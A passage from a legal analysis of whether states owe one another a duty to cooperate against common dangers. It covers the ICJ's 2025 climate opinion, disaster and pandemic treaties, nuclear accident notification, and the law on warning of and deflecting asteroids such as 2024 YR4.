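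In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice cited this order along with the Charter, the Friendly Relations Declaration, the Stockholm and Rio declarations and the many environmental treaties with cooperation clauses. It concluded that states have a customary duty to cooperate for the protection of the environment. The evidence is rather thin by the International Law Commission's standards for identifying custom. The Court referred to "the related practice of States" without describing any, and most of what it cited shows that governments often promise to cooperate, not that they do. Still, few states could credibly deny the duty after accepting so many of these texts. Foster, in *The "Duty To Cooperate"*, calls the Court's recognition of it "a breakthrough moment".

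### What cooperation in good faith requires

In its formal conclusions, the Court held that states owe one another a duty to cooperate in good faith to protect the climate and the wider environment from significant harm, and that this requires "sustained and continuous forms of co-operation". States do not have to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms of collective action. They may choose how to contribute, such as through money, technology or training, but the Court added that this does not entitle them to present their contribution as wholly voluntary and beyond scrutiny. The duty binds every state, though the Court expects more from those with greater means and greater responsibility for the problem.

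The *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969 help to explain what good faith means in a negotiation. The Court held that talks must be meaningful, and that they are not when one side insists on its own position without considering any change to it. On that standard, a government that came to every climate conference with the same refusal would breach the duty, but one that made proposals, responded to those of others and finally declined to sign probably would not.

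For climate change, the Court wrote, the duty to cooperate requires agreement on some genuine form of cooperation, such as the Paris Agreement contains, so trying to agree may not be enough. It also held that customary law is the standard for judging whether existing treaties still serve their purpose or whether states must set up new ones. If the Paris Agreement proved plainly inadequate and talks on a replacement collapsed, each government could blame the others, and some would be right. The opinion contains no method for determining fault, so a collective failure might leave nobody clearly in breach.

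A commentary on Verfassungsblog notes that the Court also did not say whether withdrawing from the climate treaties, or never joining them, could itself violate the customary duty. The commentary considers this restraint understandable in an opinion that was not about any particular state. The Court's reasoning suggests a breach in at least some cases, since a state that left the Paris Agreement and put nothing in its place would struggle to show that its cooperation was sustained or continuous.

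Climate talks most often get stuck on who pays, and the Court largely avoided that question. It called for a climate policy with "an equitable distribution of burdens", but declined to rank one form of cooperation above another. According to a commentary published by Columbia Law School, the Court's general reluctance to engage with these distributive questions helped preserve its legitimacy. That may be so, but the Court's approach leaves a poor country with a right to be heard and consulted, and no specific sum it could claim under customary law.

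### Beyond the environment

The Court recognised a customary duty to cooperate "for the protection of the environment" and did not decide whether custom also obliges states to cooperate against epidemics, earthquakes or famine. But it explained the environmental duty partly by observing that "unco-ordinated individual efforts by States may not lead to a meaningful result", which is also true of many other dangers.

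How well this argument carries over depends on how individual efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems this way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Emissions cuts add up across all countries, so one country achieves little alone. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did least, because a virus that survived anywhere could spread again. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one successful mission protects everyone.

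The Court's argument therefore applies to infectious disease at least as strongly as to climate change, since one government that hides an outbreak can undo everyone else's work. It fits the asteroid less well, because a single state might deflect it without consulting anyone. The more likely failure there is that each capable state waits for another to pay. Cooperation would help with that too, but the Court was describing states that act separately rather than states that fail to act.

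A more basic objection is also that the usefulness of cooperation gives states a reason to adopt a rule but does not show that they have adopted one. Governments acting alone also do badly against tax evasion, but few lawyers would infer that custom obliges them to agree on common tax rates. The Court itself relied first on half a century of environmental treaties and declarations, and only then on the argument about uncoordinated efforts. Extending its conclusion to other dangers would require similar material for each one. There is a great deal for infectious disease but hardly any for large volcanic eruptions.

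The duty to cooperate on the environment also rests on each state's existing duty to take care not to cause significant harm to the climate. The Court described cooperation as "intrinsically linked" to that duty. No state has a comparable duty to prevent an earthquake in another country, so a duty to cooperate on earthquakes would lack this basis.

However, some of the Court's statements are not limited to the environment. It wrote that the duty to cooperate "lies at the core" of the UN Charter, and called cooperation a paramount principle in solving global problems. A lawyer for an endangered country could reasonably argue from these passages that states owe each other some cooperation against any grave common danger. That would probably mean answering requests, sharing information that is easy to share, and not refusing to talk. To prove a duty to do more, the lawyer would need a text in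 which governments had agreed to it.

### Disasters

No global treaty covers disasters in general. Governments founded an International Relief Union in 1927 after a campaign by an Italian senator, Giovanni Ciraolo, but it did very little and faded away. The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2007 and adopted a full set of articles in June 2016.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) define a disaster as a calamitous event, or series of events, that results in widespread loss of life, great human suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage, "thereby seriously disrupting the functioning of society". An earthquake, a long drought and an explosion at a chemical plant can all qualify, because the definition does not depend on the cause, though the articles do not apply where humanitarian law governs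 the response. The event must already have resulted in harm, so an approaching danger does not count as a disaster. However, Article 9 requires each state to reduce the risk of disasters beforehand, for example through risk assessments and early warning systems.

Under Article 7, states "shall, as appropriate, cooperate" with each other, the UN, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and others that bring help. Article 8 lists what this can include after a disaster strikes, such as relief workers, equipment, and scientific and medical resources. Countries with spare field hospitals do not have to send them. In 2011 the Commission asked governments whether the duty to cooperate includes a duty to help when a stricken country asks, and most of those that replied said no. Under the final text, a state that receives a request must consider it quickly and reply, but it may refuse.

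The affected state has firmer duties. It must protect people on its territory, and under Article 11 it must seek outside help if a disaster "manifestly exceeds its national response capacity". This put the modest form of Seamone's argument into a legal text. Several governments objected that existing law contained no such duty. The Commission acknowledged that the articles mix rules that already bind states with proposals for new ones, but it did not classify every article.

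Article 13 protects the affected state's sovereignty by requiring its consent to outside relief, but the state may not withhold that consent arbitrarily. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a refusal is not arbitrary if the state can and will cope alone, or has accepted enough help from someone else. If neither is true and the offer meets the conditions in the articles, there is a strong inference that the refusal is arbitrary. In May 2008 Cyclone Nargis killed some 138,000 people in Myanmar, and the military government kept most foreign relief workers out for weeks. The government would have had difficulty rebutting the inference of arbitrariness, but the articles would not have allowed anyone to deliver aid by force.

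The General Assembly decided in December 2024 to turn the articles into a binding treaty by the end of 2027. More than 25 governments and regional groups proposed amendments, according to WEDO's *Towards a Legally Binding Convention on the Protection of Persons* (2026), a guide for campaigners. In April 2026 a working group met to combine them with the Commission's text, and a preparatory committee met from 31 August to 4 September. The treaty conference is scheduled for 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if necessary, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page on the talks. The United Nations has announced that the conference will not meet in Manila as planned and that it is considering a new location. As of December 2026, governments have a combined text to negotiate from but have not yet adopted a treaty.

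The conference's mandate is for governments to conclude a legally binding instrument "without prejudice to the legal effects of any particular provisions". This wording lets negotiators include clauses that impose no obligations, even though the treaty as a whole is binding. The articles most likely to be weakened this way are presumably those on seeking help and on arbitrarily refusing it, since governments disputed the duty to seek help from the start.

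The Red Cross federation has campaigned for the treaty with the support of more than ten astronauts. In September 2026 its UN observer, Dylan Winder, pointed out that treaties protect astronauts in distress, while no comprehensive global treaty helps a flooded city, as Crónica's *Cruz Roja y astronautas exigen pacto global para personas ante catástrofes naturales* (2026) reported. The comparison is fair, because under the Rescue Agreement of 1968, if a spacecraft's crew comes down on the high seas, parties that can help must do so if necessary. Governments can therefore write a duty to rescue foreigners when they want one, although this one covers very few people, whose rescue would usually cost little.

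Winder's hopes for the disaster treaty were mostly practical. He expected faster deployment of relief teams and simpler customs and border formalities for essential supplies, after a year in which more than 350 disasters had affected over 110 million people. These would be real gains, since supplies can't help anyone while they are held at customs. But such measures make it easier to give help without requiring anyone to give it.

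### Warnings from bystanders

A state may know of a danger that it did not cause and that does not threaten it. *Corfu Channel* established that Albania had to warn ships of mines in its own waters, but the judges did not say whether another country that knew of the mines would also have had to warn them. *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2025) discusses a state whose instruments reveal a coming earthquake in another country, and another whose tracking network finds that two other states' satellites may collide. It reports that no comprehensive treaty requires either state to share what it knows.

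They argue that soft law and scattered treaty clauses, read together, point to an emerging customary duty to warn, and that states should owe this duty to the international community as a whole. Some of the clauses are quite strong. Under Article 198 of the law of the sea convention, any state that becomes aware of an imminent danger of pollution damage to the marine environment must immediately notify the states it thinks likely to be affected. The duty depends only on knowledge, so a government must give notice even if the leaking tanker is not its own.

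There is also some state practice. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in January 1978, President Jimmy Carter telephoned the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, within minutes and offered help. But Carter was warning a close ally about a Soviet embarrassment, so his call is weak evidence of a legal duty. Dasgupta and Gupta write that states often exchange such information without always regarding it as an obligation, and they argue largely about what the law should become. Still, a duty to pass on a warning would take so little effort and save so many lives that it is probably the easiest extension of the law to defend.

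### Epidemics

Governments have cooperated by treaty against infectious disease for much longer than against other disasters. They began with cholera in the 1850s, when delegates were still debating whether bacteria or bad air caused it, according to KJZZ's *Did Russia play by the rules in reporting lab worker's death?* (2026). The present rules, the International Health Regulations, have 197 parties, partly because the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) makes new regulations binding on every member that does not reject them within a set period. The United States left WHO in January 2026 but remains bound by the Regulations, apart from some recent amendments that it rejected.

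A state's main duty is to notify WHO of certain health events within 24 hours of assessing them, and then to keep supplying details. A single case of smallpox or of a new type of human influenza triggers this duty automatically. For other events, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The state must notify WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. The threshold is deliberately low, and most of the thousands of notifications WHO receives each year turn out to be false alarms.

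The Regulations' duties to help other states are much weaker. Under Article 44, parties undertake to collaborate "to the extent possible" in detecting and responding to outbreaks, providing technical and logistical support, and raising money for poorer countries' health systems. During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought enough vaccine for their populations several times over while poorer ones waited. It would be hard to show that this breached Article 44, because each rich country could reply that it had done what was possible once its own people were safe.

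A death in Siberia tested the notification rules in October 2026. Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old employee of a plague research institute in Irkutsk, died after treatment for severe pneumonia. WHO learned of her death from media reports on 2 October and wrote to Moscow the next day. On 6 October the Russian authorities replied that Irkutsk had no plague cases and that people who had been in contact with her had tested negative. They did not make clear whether Shipilova herself had been tested, according to The Korea Times' *Russia tells WHO there are no plague cases in Siberian city* (2026). WHO still had no confirmed diagnosis when it published a formal notice on 10 October.

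Russia never notified WHO of the death. It had a fairly clear reason to do so, because pneumonic plague is on the list of diseases that require an assessment, and a fatal pneumonia in someone who worked with plague is serious and unusual. Russia's answer to WHO's inquiry is harder to judge. States must answer such inquiries within 24 hours, but an acknowledgement or initial reply is enough. At some point before 6 October, Russia had told WHO that it was investigating whether plague was the cause. Alexandra Phelan, a global health lawyer at Johns Hopkins University, told KJZZ that the response was delayed and not comprehensive.

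Judy Twigg argues in Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting* (2026) that if the institute had let a pathogen escape, no international instrument would oblige Russia to say so. She is right that there is no global registry of high-containment laboratories and that states have no general duty to report infections that staff catch at work. But if an infection is serious enough to require notification, the Regulations also oblige the state to report the source of the risk "where possible". A government that knew the source was its own laboratory could hardly claim that reporting it was impossible, so the gap is narrower than she suggests. It is widest for small accidents, which would show that a laboratory was unsafe before a serious accident happened.

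### The Pandemic Agreement

After Covid-19, governments tried to write firmer duties. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body of member states, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it does not bind anyone yet. Member states left the most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the products that come from them, for an annex, and missed their first deadline of May 2026 for finishing it. On 13 November 2026 they ended another round of talks without a final text and recommitted to finishing by May 2027, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports. Governments can start considering ratification only after the Assembly adopts the annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026). The agreement then needs sixty ratifications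 to take effect.

Some of its duties, such as improving surveillance, would apply at all times. The strongest would begin with a pandemic emergency, meaning an outbreak that is spreading widely between countries, or is at high risk of doing so, that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and that needs a coordinated international response. During such an emergency, manufacturers taking part in the scheme would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their production of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests, at least half of it as a donation. Manufacturers would owe this under contracts with WHO, and governments would not themselves owe doses, even if the world's only vaccine were made in their country.

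Other clauses protect national discretion. Many apply "as appropriate" or within the limits of national law and available resources. The transfer of vaccine technology must be "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines to mean that the transfer is willing. WHO gets no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

Countries disagree over what the annex should give a country in return for sharing a dangerous virus. Wealthier countries want a database where governments quickly upload pathogen data for any scientist to use. Data was shared openly in this way in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus and companies soon began designing vaccines from it. Poorer countries got those vaccines later than wealthier ones. Suerie Moon, of the Geneva Graduate Institute, told KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed* (2026) that poorer countries want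 "ironclad guarantees" that they will get drugs and vaccines if they share samples. Some of them would let only registered users who have signed a contract with WHO see the data.

Delegates had not settled which pathogens the system would cover. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports a draft definition that includes any pathogen that could spread steadily among humans and cause a pandemic emergency. Governments still had to decide whether to add a list of examples and whether to leave out influenza, for which WHO already has a separate sharing scheme. Their September talks on the definition ended without consensus, though delegations saw their positions converging.

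These negotiations suggest that the general duty to cooperate under customary law doesn't oblige states with vaccines to share them in a pandemic. If it did, poorer countries would have less need to bargain for access by holding back samples. This evidence isn't decisive, because they might still want a treaty to settle the quantities. But delegates on both sides are treating access to vaccines as something to obtain by agreement, much as Tuvalu obtained Australia's promise of disaster relief.

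### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. On 28 April, radiation monitors at a Swedish power station over a thousand kilometres away detected contamination, which alerted other countries. Moscow confirmed the accident that evening. Governments responded unusually quickly, and on 26 September they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later and now has about 130 parties.

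The duty begins when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state responsible for the facility must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must also pass on information others need to limit the damage, such as the likely cause, the composition of the release and the weather. The convention covers reactors wherever they are, including those in submarines and satellites.

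This duty is more precise than those in the disaster articles and has fewer qualifying phrases. It concerns information that the state already has and can easily send, though doing so may be embarrassing. States can avoid the duty mainly because the convention does not define radiological significance and lets the state where the accident happens judge it first. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. An international group of scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied any accident and notified nobody. The concentrations over most of Europe were far too low to harm anyone, so even if the scientists were right, Russia could have argued that it owed its neighbours no notice.

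The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. States may report them, and the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would do so voluntarily. An accidental detonation on a missile base could kill far more people than Chernobyl did, but governments evidently preferred to control what they disclosed about their arsenals.

On the same day, governments adopted a companion treaty on assistance after nuclear accidents. A party that needs help may ask any other party for it, wherever the accident began. That party must promptly decide whether it is in a position to help, and tell the requesting state what it can offer and on what terms. The Commission's disaster articles, thirty years later, likewise require states to answer a request but let them decide what the answer will be.

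### The reasons governments give

None of these texts cites a right to survival as its basis. The International Law Commission's disaster articles come closest, since their stated purpose is to meet "the essential needs of the persons concerned, with full respect for their rights". Essential needs after an earthquake are water, food, shelter and medical care, which nearly matches Seamone's list of what survival requires. The rights belong to individuals, and the commentary mentions the right to life among them. The preamble adds a reason that concerns other countries, solidarity in international relations. But the Commission placed the duty to meet those needs mainly on the affected state, as human rights treaties do, and asked only for appropriate cooperation from everyone else.

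The International Health Regulations aim to control the international spread of disease without unnecessary interference with traffic and trade. The reference to trade goes back to the nineteenth century, when ports lost money during quarantines. It is still useful because a government is more willing to report an outbreak if other countries will not close their borders at once. The preamble to the Pandemic Agreement refers to consequences for lives, livelihoods, societies and economies. The notification convention aims to minimise radiological consequences across borders, and its companion aims to protect "life, property and the environment".

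These purposes explain why the duties apply to ordinary emergencies as well as catastrophic ones. A reactor leak that might force a neighbouring state to discard a season's milk triggers the same duty to notify as one that might force it to evacuate its capital. This is sensible for warnings, because officials often cannot tell in the first hours how serious an accident is, but it is less satisfactory for assistance. A duty based on survival would presumably grow stronger when a whole people might die. Under the disaster articles and the nuclear assistance treaty, however, a state that could prevent those deaths would still owe only a prompt reply to a request for help.

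The preamble to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warns that the consequences of nuclear weapons "pose grave implications for human survival". The treaty also requires each party "in a position to do so" to provide technical, material and financial help to other parties that have suffered from the use or testing of nuclear weapons. More than seventy states have joined it, none of which has nuclear weapons.

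## Asteroid impacts

The duty of prevention concerns what states do or permit, so it does not oblige any state to stop an asteroid that is naturally on course for the Earth. A duty to warn or to help has to come from space law, human rights or the general duty to cooperate. When Seamone argued for cooperative preservation in 2002, he could draw only on hypothetical impacts, but governments had to deal with a real threat in early 2025.

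Large asteroid impacts are rare, and astronomers can predict only some of them. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, estimate that an asteroid wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region, strikes about once every 30,000 years, and one wider than a kilometre about once every 500,000. Astronomers have found nearly all of those wider than a kilometre, but only about 43 percent of the estimated 25,000 objects above 140 metres that could come near the Earth, according to Koplow (2024), in *Planetary Defense*. Smaller ones often arrive undetected. In 2013, a 19-metre object that nobody had detected exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and sent more than a thousand people to hospital.

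### 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had just passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. The University of Hawaii operates the telescope and NASA funds the search, but no international rule required the United States to look for asteroids. A US law has required NASA since 2005 to search for near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide, but 2024 YR4 turned out to be less than half that size.

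Observers in many countries then measured the asteroid's position and sent their results to a shared database. NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and a third group calculated the orbit separately and compared their answers. This was voluntary too. The chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 kept rising and passed 1 percent on 27 January 2025.

Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of space agencies, observatories and individual astronomers, issued its first formal warning. According to IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), the chance of impact was 1.3 percent, and the blast could cause damage up to 50 kilometres away. The possible points of impact stretched from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. Countries on or near this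 line included Colombia, Venezuela, Nigeria, Sudan, Ethiopia, India and Bangladesh. The Express Tribune's *NASA asteroid 2024 YR4 impact risk rises to 3.1%, potential threat* (2025) reported that more than 110 million people were at risk, though an impact would have affected only a small fraction of them.

The network's coordinating officer, who works at NASA, sent the warning to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs and to the ESA official who chairs a sister body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG). The UN office passed it to national delegations in a circular. The UN had never received such a notice before (IAWN, 2025).

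This warning was probably not sent out of a sense of legal duty. The notice refers to a threshold the two groups had agreed, an impact probability above 1 percent for an object wider than about 10 metres. It also cites non-binding General Assembly resolutions, one of which merely noted the groups' establishment with satisfaction, but it mentions no obligation. A lawyer trying to prove a customary duty to warn could cite the notice as practice, but it is poor evidence of *opinio juris*, especially since sending it cost almost nothing.

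The probability continued to rise for three weeks, which was less alarming than it looked. Astronomers calculate a long, narrow region where the asteroid might be on the date in question, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that region that the Earth takes up. If the region is a hundred times as long as the Earth is wide, the chance is about 1 percent. If new measurements shrink the region to a third of its length and the Earth is still inside, the chance triples, although the asteroid's path has not changed. Further measurements then usually leave the Earth outside. The chance peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February and was down to 0.004 percent, or 1 in 26,000, by 23 February, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). The network sent this all-clear the next day under its own procedure rather than a treaty, since its steering committee had decided on 4 February to send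 one if the risk fell below 1 percent.

SMPAG's steering committee had met by video at the end of January and decided that it was too early to start work on a mission. The decision proved right, but the asteroid was about to fade from view until June 2028, and according to the first notice, the probability of impact might by then be "a couple tens of percent". If the risk had persisted, governments would have had to choose between building a spacecraft they might not need and waiting three years, which would have left four and a half years before the possible impact. No rule of international law would have required them to make that choice or to pay for a spacecraft.

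The James Webb Space Telescope measured asteroid 2024 YR4 in March 2025 at about 60 metres wide. For another year, the asteroid had a roughly 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon. New observations by the same telescope in February 2026 ruled out a lunar impact, as IAWN's *2024 YR4* reports, and the asteroid poses no significant threat to the Earth over the next century.

### The warning network and the planning group

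Both bodies originated in recommendations that the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space endorsed in 2013. IAWN finds and tracks objects and tells governments about them. In February 2025 it had 61 signatories from 28 countries, including some small private observatories. Astronomers from Moscow and from China's national observatories took part in its meeting on 2024 YR4, so the network can evidently function while their governments are at odds with Washington. But a signatory could stop contributing data without breaking international law.

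The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) prepares possible missions to respond to asteroid threats. Byers, Boley and Hook (2023), in *Planetary Defence Decision Tree*, describe it as an advisory group of 18 space agencies that receives administrative support from the UN but is not part of it. It has no treaty basis or legal personality, and its members adopt non-binding recommendations by consensus.

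This informality makes it easier for agencies of hostile states to talk to each other, but it also lets a single member block any recommendation by the group. Byers and colleagues point out that the other members could in effect continue the group without the objector. The consensus rule also does not prevent a state from launching a mission alone, or require any state to launch one. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, cite a complaint in SMPAG's own work plan that no nation seems willing to take responsibility for planetary defence. They describe what the public saw in early 2025 as "the activation of a plan to make a plan".

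SMPAG set up a working group of lawyers in 2016 to find out what the law already requires. According to SMPAG's *Meeting #14 (Feb 2020)* (2020), the agencies endorsed the group's final report as an internal document. The report gives the experts' own views and does not commit any government. The published summary (SMPAG, 2021) finds that a state must try to protect its own territory and population as far as its resources allow, but finds no obligation to help other states "in any particular way or to any particular degree".

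That wording is compatible with the general duty to cooperate, under which a government with rockets might have to respond to a request from Ethiopia and discuss the options. But the experts clearly did not think Ethiopia could demand a launch, and the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion does not change that.

The lawyers also considered false alarms. A state that issues a careful forecast in good faith owes no compensation if the asteroid misses, even if other governments have spent money on preparations. If Bangladesh had begun moving people from the coast when the risk stood at 3.1 percent, it could not have claimed the cost from NASA. A state that knowingly publishes false information, or is grossly negligent, might have to pay compensation. This distinction is sensible because agencies that feared claims would be tempted to keep quiet until they were certain.

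### Warnings under the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic agreement on what states may do in space, and all the major space powers have joined it. None of its articles mentions asteroid warnings, but the working group concluded, mainly from Articles XI and IX, that states must make information about an impact threat available.

Under Article XI, parties that conduct activities in outer space agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and the scientific community of the results "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". The public includes people other than a state's own citizens. However, the duty covers only the results of activities in space. Read literally, it applied to the James Webb telescope's measurements of 2024 YR4 in March 2025 but not to the asteroid's discovery three months earlier by a ground-based telescope in Chile. The summary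 does not draw this distinction, and a court might avoid it because the result is so odd. A government could also argue that publishing data from a secret military satellite was not practicable.

Article V imposes a much firmer duty on parties to immediately inform the other parties or the Secretary-General of anything they discover in outer space that could endanger the life or health of astronauts. An impact on the Moon in 2032 would have thrown out debris, possibly while American or Chinese astronauts were there. A state that knew of the 4 percent chance of this impact arguably had to report it under Article V. No clause as clear protected the people living along the line from Colombia to Bangladesh.

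The drafters wrote a duty to warn for astronauts and could have written one for people on Earth, so the reading closer to the text is that the duty does not extend to them. Seamone, however, thought that the duties towards astronauts pointed to a wider purpose of mutual help against dangers in space, and it would be strange to require a warning for a handful of astronauts but not for a city.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires parties to be guided by cooperation and mutual assistance, and to conduct their activities in space with "due regard" to the interests of other parties. A country threatened by an asteroid has an interest in knowing about it, but the article governs how states behave in space, not natural dangers that come from it. It provides for consultation only when a planned activity might interfere with other states' activities in space. A government preparing to deflect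 an asteroid would have to consult the owner of a satellite in the way, but this provision would not require it to consult the country where the asteroid might come down.

The working group also argued, without relying on the treaty, that "elementary considerations of humanity", the phrase the International Court of Justice used in *Corfu Channel*, sometimes require states to share information that can save lives. This is probably the best basis for a duty to share, because it applies wherever the telescope is. Marboe, Steinkogler and Soucek (2021), in *Legal Aspects of Planetary Defence*, add the UN's 1986 principles on remote sensing, which call on states to disclose information that could avert harm to the Earth's natural environment. Those principles are soft law, though, and they concern satellites that observe the Earth.

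Under these sources together, a government that kept a coming impact secret would probably break the law. It could tell the governments of other countries instead of warning their inhabitants directly, and those governments would then have to warn their own people under the right to life. The distinction hardly mattered in 2025, because NASA and ESA published the figures online at the same time.

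### When a deflection falls short

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. The test showed that a collision can change an asteroid's path.

A tiny push can be enough to deflect an asteroid if it comes early. If a spacecraft changes the asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second ten years before the impact, multiplying that change by the time gives a shift of about 3,200 kilometres (0.01 metres per second × 316 million seconds). The actual shift is typically about three times as large, because the push also changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun, so it arrives earlier or later at each pass. A shift of about 9,500 kilometres would turn a direct hit into a miss, since the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres. But if the spacecraft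 delivers only a third of the push, the asteroid still hits the Earth, in a different place.

Byers and colleagues discuss an exercise with an imaginary asteroid, written for a 2023 specialist conference. Pushing the asteroid east required the smaller shift to make it miss the Earth, but an incomplete push would have moved the impact point across several African countries that had not been in danger, including Mozambique. Pushing it west meant moving the impact point more than twice as far, across the Atlantic and then parts of the United States and Mexico with far fewer people. If a westward push was feasible, due diligence would seem to favour it. The United States would then have had to risk an impact on its own territory to spare Mozambique.

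A deflection, unlike the asteroid itself, is a state's own activity, so the duty of prevention applies to it. The launching state would have to assess the risk and notify and consult the countries along the path of possible impact points, though they would have no veto. According to Kendal and colleagues, lawyers for the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) agreed that moving the risk from one region to another is "extremely problematic".

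The 1972 Liability Convention is stricter than the duty of prevention, because a launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. Suppose that Japan tried to save Ethiopia from an asteroid, but the spacecraft delivered too little push and the asteroid struck India. The Convention covers damage "caused by" a space object, but here the asteroid did the damage. The working group thought the connection would ordinarily be close enough, because the spacecraft had changed the asteroid's path, but that other influences on the path could complicate the analysis. Kendal and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Convention applies at all. India would have a strong case if astronomers had been sure the asteroid was heading for Ethiopia. If they had known only that it would fall somewhere between Ethiopia and Bangladesh, Japan could reply that India might have been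 hit anyway.

If the Convention does apply, Japan would owe India compensation for every death and ruined building, even if its engineers had been careful. Ethiopia, which the mission saved, would owe nothing under the Convention. If Japan had not acted, it would not have owed anyone anything. Kendal and colleagues therefore argue that the Convention discourages action. They are right about the incentive, but a government facing a disaster on this scale is unlikely to decide based on a compensation claim alone.

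Without the rule, people who had been safe and had never asked for a rescue would bear the losses if it failed. It would be better to keep the rule and share the cost. States along the line could waive their claims in advance or agree on a common fund, and the working group recommended discussing liability before a mission. Kendal and colleagues suggest that if states adopt a detailed SMPAG plan by consensus, all of them might count as having procured the launch and so share the liability. They concede that current law is unlikely to support this. It might also deter small states from taking part in SMPAG, since each launching state is liable for the whole sum.

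### Nuclear explosions in space

A spacecraft like the one NASA tested might well have been enough to deflect an object 60 metres wide. Many specialists think that only a nuclear explosion would release enough energy to deflect an asteroid that is very large or that astronomers find late. The usual proposal, which nobody has tried, is to detonate the device a short distance away, so that radiation vaporises part of the surface and the escaping vapour pushes the asteroid aside.

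Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other way. James Green, in *Planetary Defense*, concludes that a state may launch a nuclear device from the Earth straight at an asteroid, because it would not be placing or stationing the device in space. Koplow, more cautiously, thinks a mission might be designed to avoid the three prohibitions. Whether a state may keep a device waiting in orbit depends on whether the device is a weapon. One scholar has argued that it would not be a weapon if its purpose was peaceful, since the rock with which David killed Goliath became a weapon only when he used it. Green, whose view SMPAG's lawyers share, replies that the device would still be a weapon, just as a gun used as a doorstop is still a gun.

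The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a greater obstacle. It prohibits its parties from carrying out a nuclear test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space or under water, at any place under their jurisdiction or control. Koplow calls this a categorical prohibition of a nuclear mission against an asteroid, and the working group agrees. Green reaches the same conclusion with more hesitation. He convincingly answers the argument that no state controls an asteroid by pointing out that a state would control the spacecraft carrying the bomb. Kendal and colleagues think the treaty might allow an explosion far from the Earth, because they take its purpose to be keeping radioactivity out of the human environment. But the negotiators added "any other nuclear explosion" so that nobody could escape the ban by calling an explosion peaceful.

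Three nuclear powers, China, France and North Korea, never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty. China could therefore use a nuclear device against an asteroid without violating the treaty, while the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom could not.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions everywhere, but it is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Even so, states that have signed it must not defeat its object and purpose. Koplow argues that any nuclear explosion would do so, citing a 2016 Security Council resolution. He slightly overstates his evidence, since the Council only took note of a statement to this effect by its five permanent members, though those five would find it hard to disown their statement. Green regards Koplow's argument as disputed. He also thinks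 that if customary international law has come to prohibit nuclear tests, the prohibition probably does not extend to other nuclear explosions.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments wrote with war in mind, bars its parties from assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone to do what it prohibits, including using a nuclear explosive device. Nigeria, Bangladesh, Ecuador and Venezuela had all joined before the warning about the asteroid 2024 YR4. If the asteroid had been much larger and only a nuclear explosion could have stopped it, these countries would arguably have broken the treaty by asking a nuclear power to act.

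### Ways round the bans

A state may leave the test ban treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests, and an approaching asteroid would surely qualify. Green accepts that this would be lawful, but he worries about nuclear powers leaving the agreements that restrain them, and three months may be too long to wait. Alternatively, all the parties could agree to suspend the treaty for one mission. In principle he prefers this to the other existing options, because nearly all states would take part in the decision and the ban would resume afterwards. But he doubts that it would work, because any of the roughly 125 parties could refuse.

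Many writers have relied on self-defence to justify missions against asteroids. Green rightly rejects this, because self-defence is an exception to the ban on using force against states, and a mission against an asteroid does not use force against a state.

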